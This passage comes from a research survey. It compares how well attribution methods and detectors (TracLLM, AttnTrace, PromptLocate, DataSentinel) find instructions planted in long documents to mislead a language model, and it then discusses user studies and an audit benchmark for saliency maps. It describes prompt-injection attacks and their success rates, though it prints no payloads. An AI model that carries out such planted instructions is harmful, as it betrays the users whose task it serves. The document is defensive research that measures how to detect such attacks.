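| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 456 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 411 |
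| Testing each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 22 |

Some planted text runs across two passages, so a long document contains about six correct passages. A method that picks only five can reach a recall of at most about 0.82. AttnTrace is close to that maximum, while the gradient is no better than chance.

Each planted passage is enough by itself, as in the OR case, so testing each passage alone finds them but removing one at a time does not. Testing each passage alone fails in the AND case. When two planted passages misled GPT-4o-mini only in combination, this method's recall fell to 0.14 on long documents, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. AttnTrace reached 0.98 on the same kind of test.

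TracLLM divides the input into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring groups and splits them until single passages remain. It gives each passage the highest of three scores, which come from sampled Shapley values, removing the passage, and testing it alone. AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets of the passages and measures the attention from the answer to the five most attended tokens in each passage. It uses subsets because attention is divided among the planted passages when several are present together.

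Removing the selected passages tests a method without relying on precision or recall. When each long document contained three planted instructions, the model gave the wrong answer in 77% of cases. Removing the five passages that TracLLM selected reduced this to 3%.

However, selecting five passages suits a test with five planted ones. With a single planted instruction, TracLLM's recall rose to 0.93, but its precision fell to 0.24, which is close to the best possible when five passages are selected.

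### Text that the model did not follow

Attribution methods did much worse in *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where the task was to mark the exact words of the planted text. The paper tested three methods, which score each input segment by its effect alone, the effect of removing it, or its Shapley value. It measured accuracy with ROUGE-L, an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that the marked and planted text share in the same order. Across seven kinds of attack, the attribution methods scored between 0.21 and 0.78, while PromptLocate, a specialised detector, scored between 0.94 and 0.98.

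Part of this gap comes from deciding how much text to mark. One version of each attribution method marked only the highest-scoring segment, which is too little if the planted text covers several segments. The other marked every segment above a threshold. Jia and colleagues write that they chose the threshold whose marked text was least similar to the planted text on validation data, even though higher similarity is better. If this is not a wording error, it put the attribution methods at a serious disadvantage.

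A more fundamental reason they give is that attribution scores explain the response the model actually wrote, so the scores become less informative when the model does not follow the planted instruction. Suppose a planted sentence asks for a wrong date, but the model gives the right date, which it found elsewhere in the document. A correct attribution would credit the sentence with the right date, but a test that uses the planted sentence as the ground truth would wrongly count this as a failure.

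Planted text can also disrupt the original task without getting the model to carry out the new one. If the model writes something useless instead of summarising a report, the planted text caused the failure, but no particular word in the response has to come from it. Explaining the difference between this response and the one the model gives without the planted text would be more useful, but an investigator would first have to know which text to remove.

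PromptLocate avoids this problem because it looks for suspicious text whether or not the model followed it. But its test inputs were short, averaging about 80 words in one experiment. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the long documents from the AttnTrace tests, 93% of the tokens it marked were clean.

False alarms matter even more when nobody has reported a wrong answer. DataSentinel, a detector that classifies whole inputs, flagged every clean long document in the AttnTrace tests. When it received only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of the successful attacks, depending on the type of attack. If one document in 1,000 contains planted text, a false-alarm rate of 6% would produce about 60 false alarms for each document that does.

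### What recent user studies measure

User studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely ask people to find a fault they have not heard about. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. A convincing map of a faulty model would score well on both questions. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked participants to mark misleading concepts in two interpretable models. But the instructions first explained shortcuts using the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, so participants knew what kind of fault to look for.

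*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to measuring usefulness. Participants studied a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new images. One classifier had learned from a biased set of husky and wolf images. A third group saw maps of what stands out in each image, computed without the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who had no explanation, so a misleading map can be worse than none. Someone who can predict a model's decisions may still fail to judge that the model is unfit for use.

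### A test that resembles an audit

A benchmark for audits would give participants a mix of faulty and normal models without telling them which shortcuts to expect or how many models have one. The shortcuts should differ in size, visibility and frequency, and some should be missing from the first images participants see. Participants would decide whether to approve each model and name any fault they suspect, because rejecting a faulty model for the wrong reason does not help to repair it. A control group would see only the predictions.

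The results should include the number of false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 models are faulty. Auditors with saliency maps reject 8 of these and 27 of the 90 normal models, while auditors without maps reject 5 faulty and 9 normal models. The maps help auditors find 3 more faults but add 18 false alarms, or 6 for each additional fault. That may be acceptable for a cancer detector if checking an alarm takes an hour, but not if each alarm delays treatment for months. Running the same audit with several attribution methods would also show whether the methods with the highest recall on planted features help people find the most faults.
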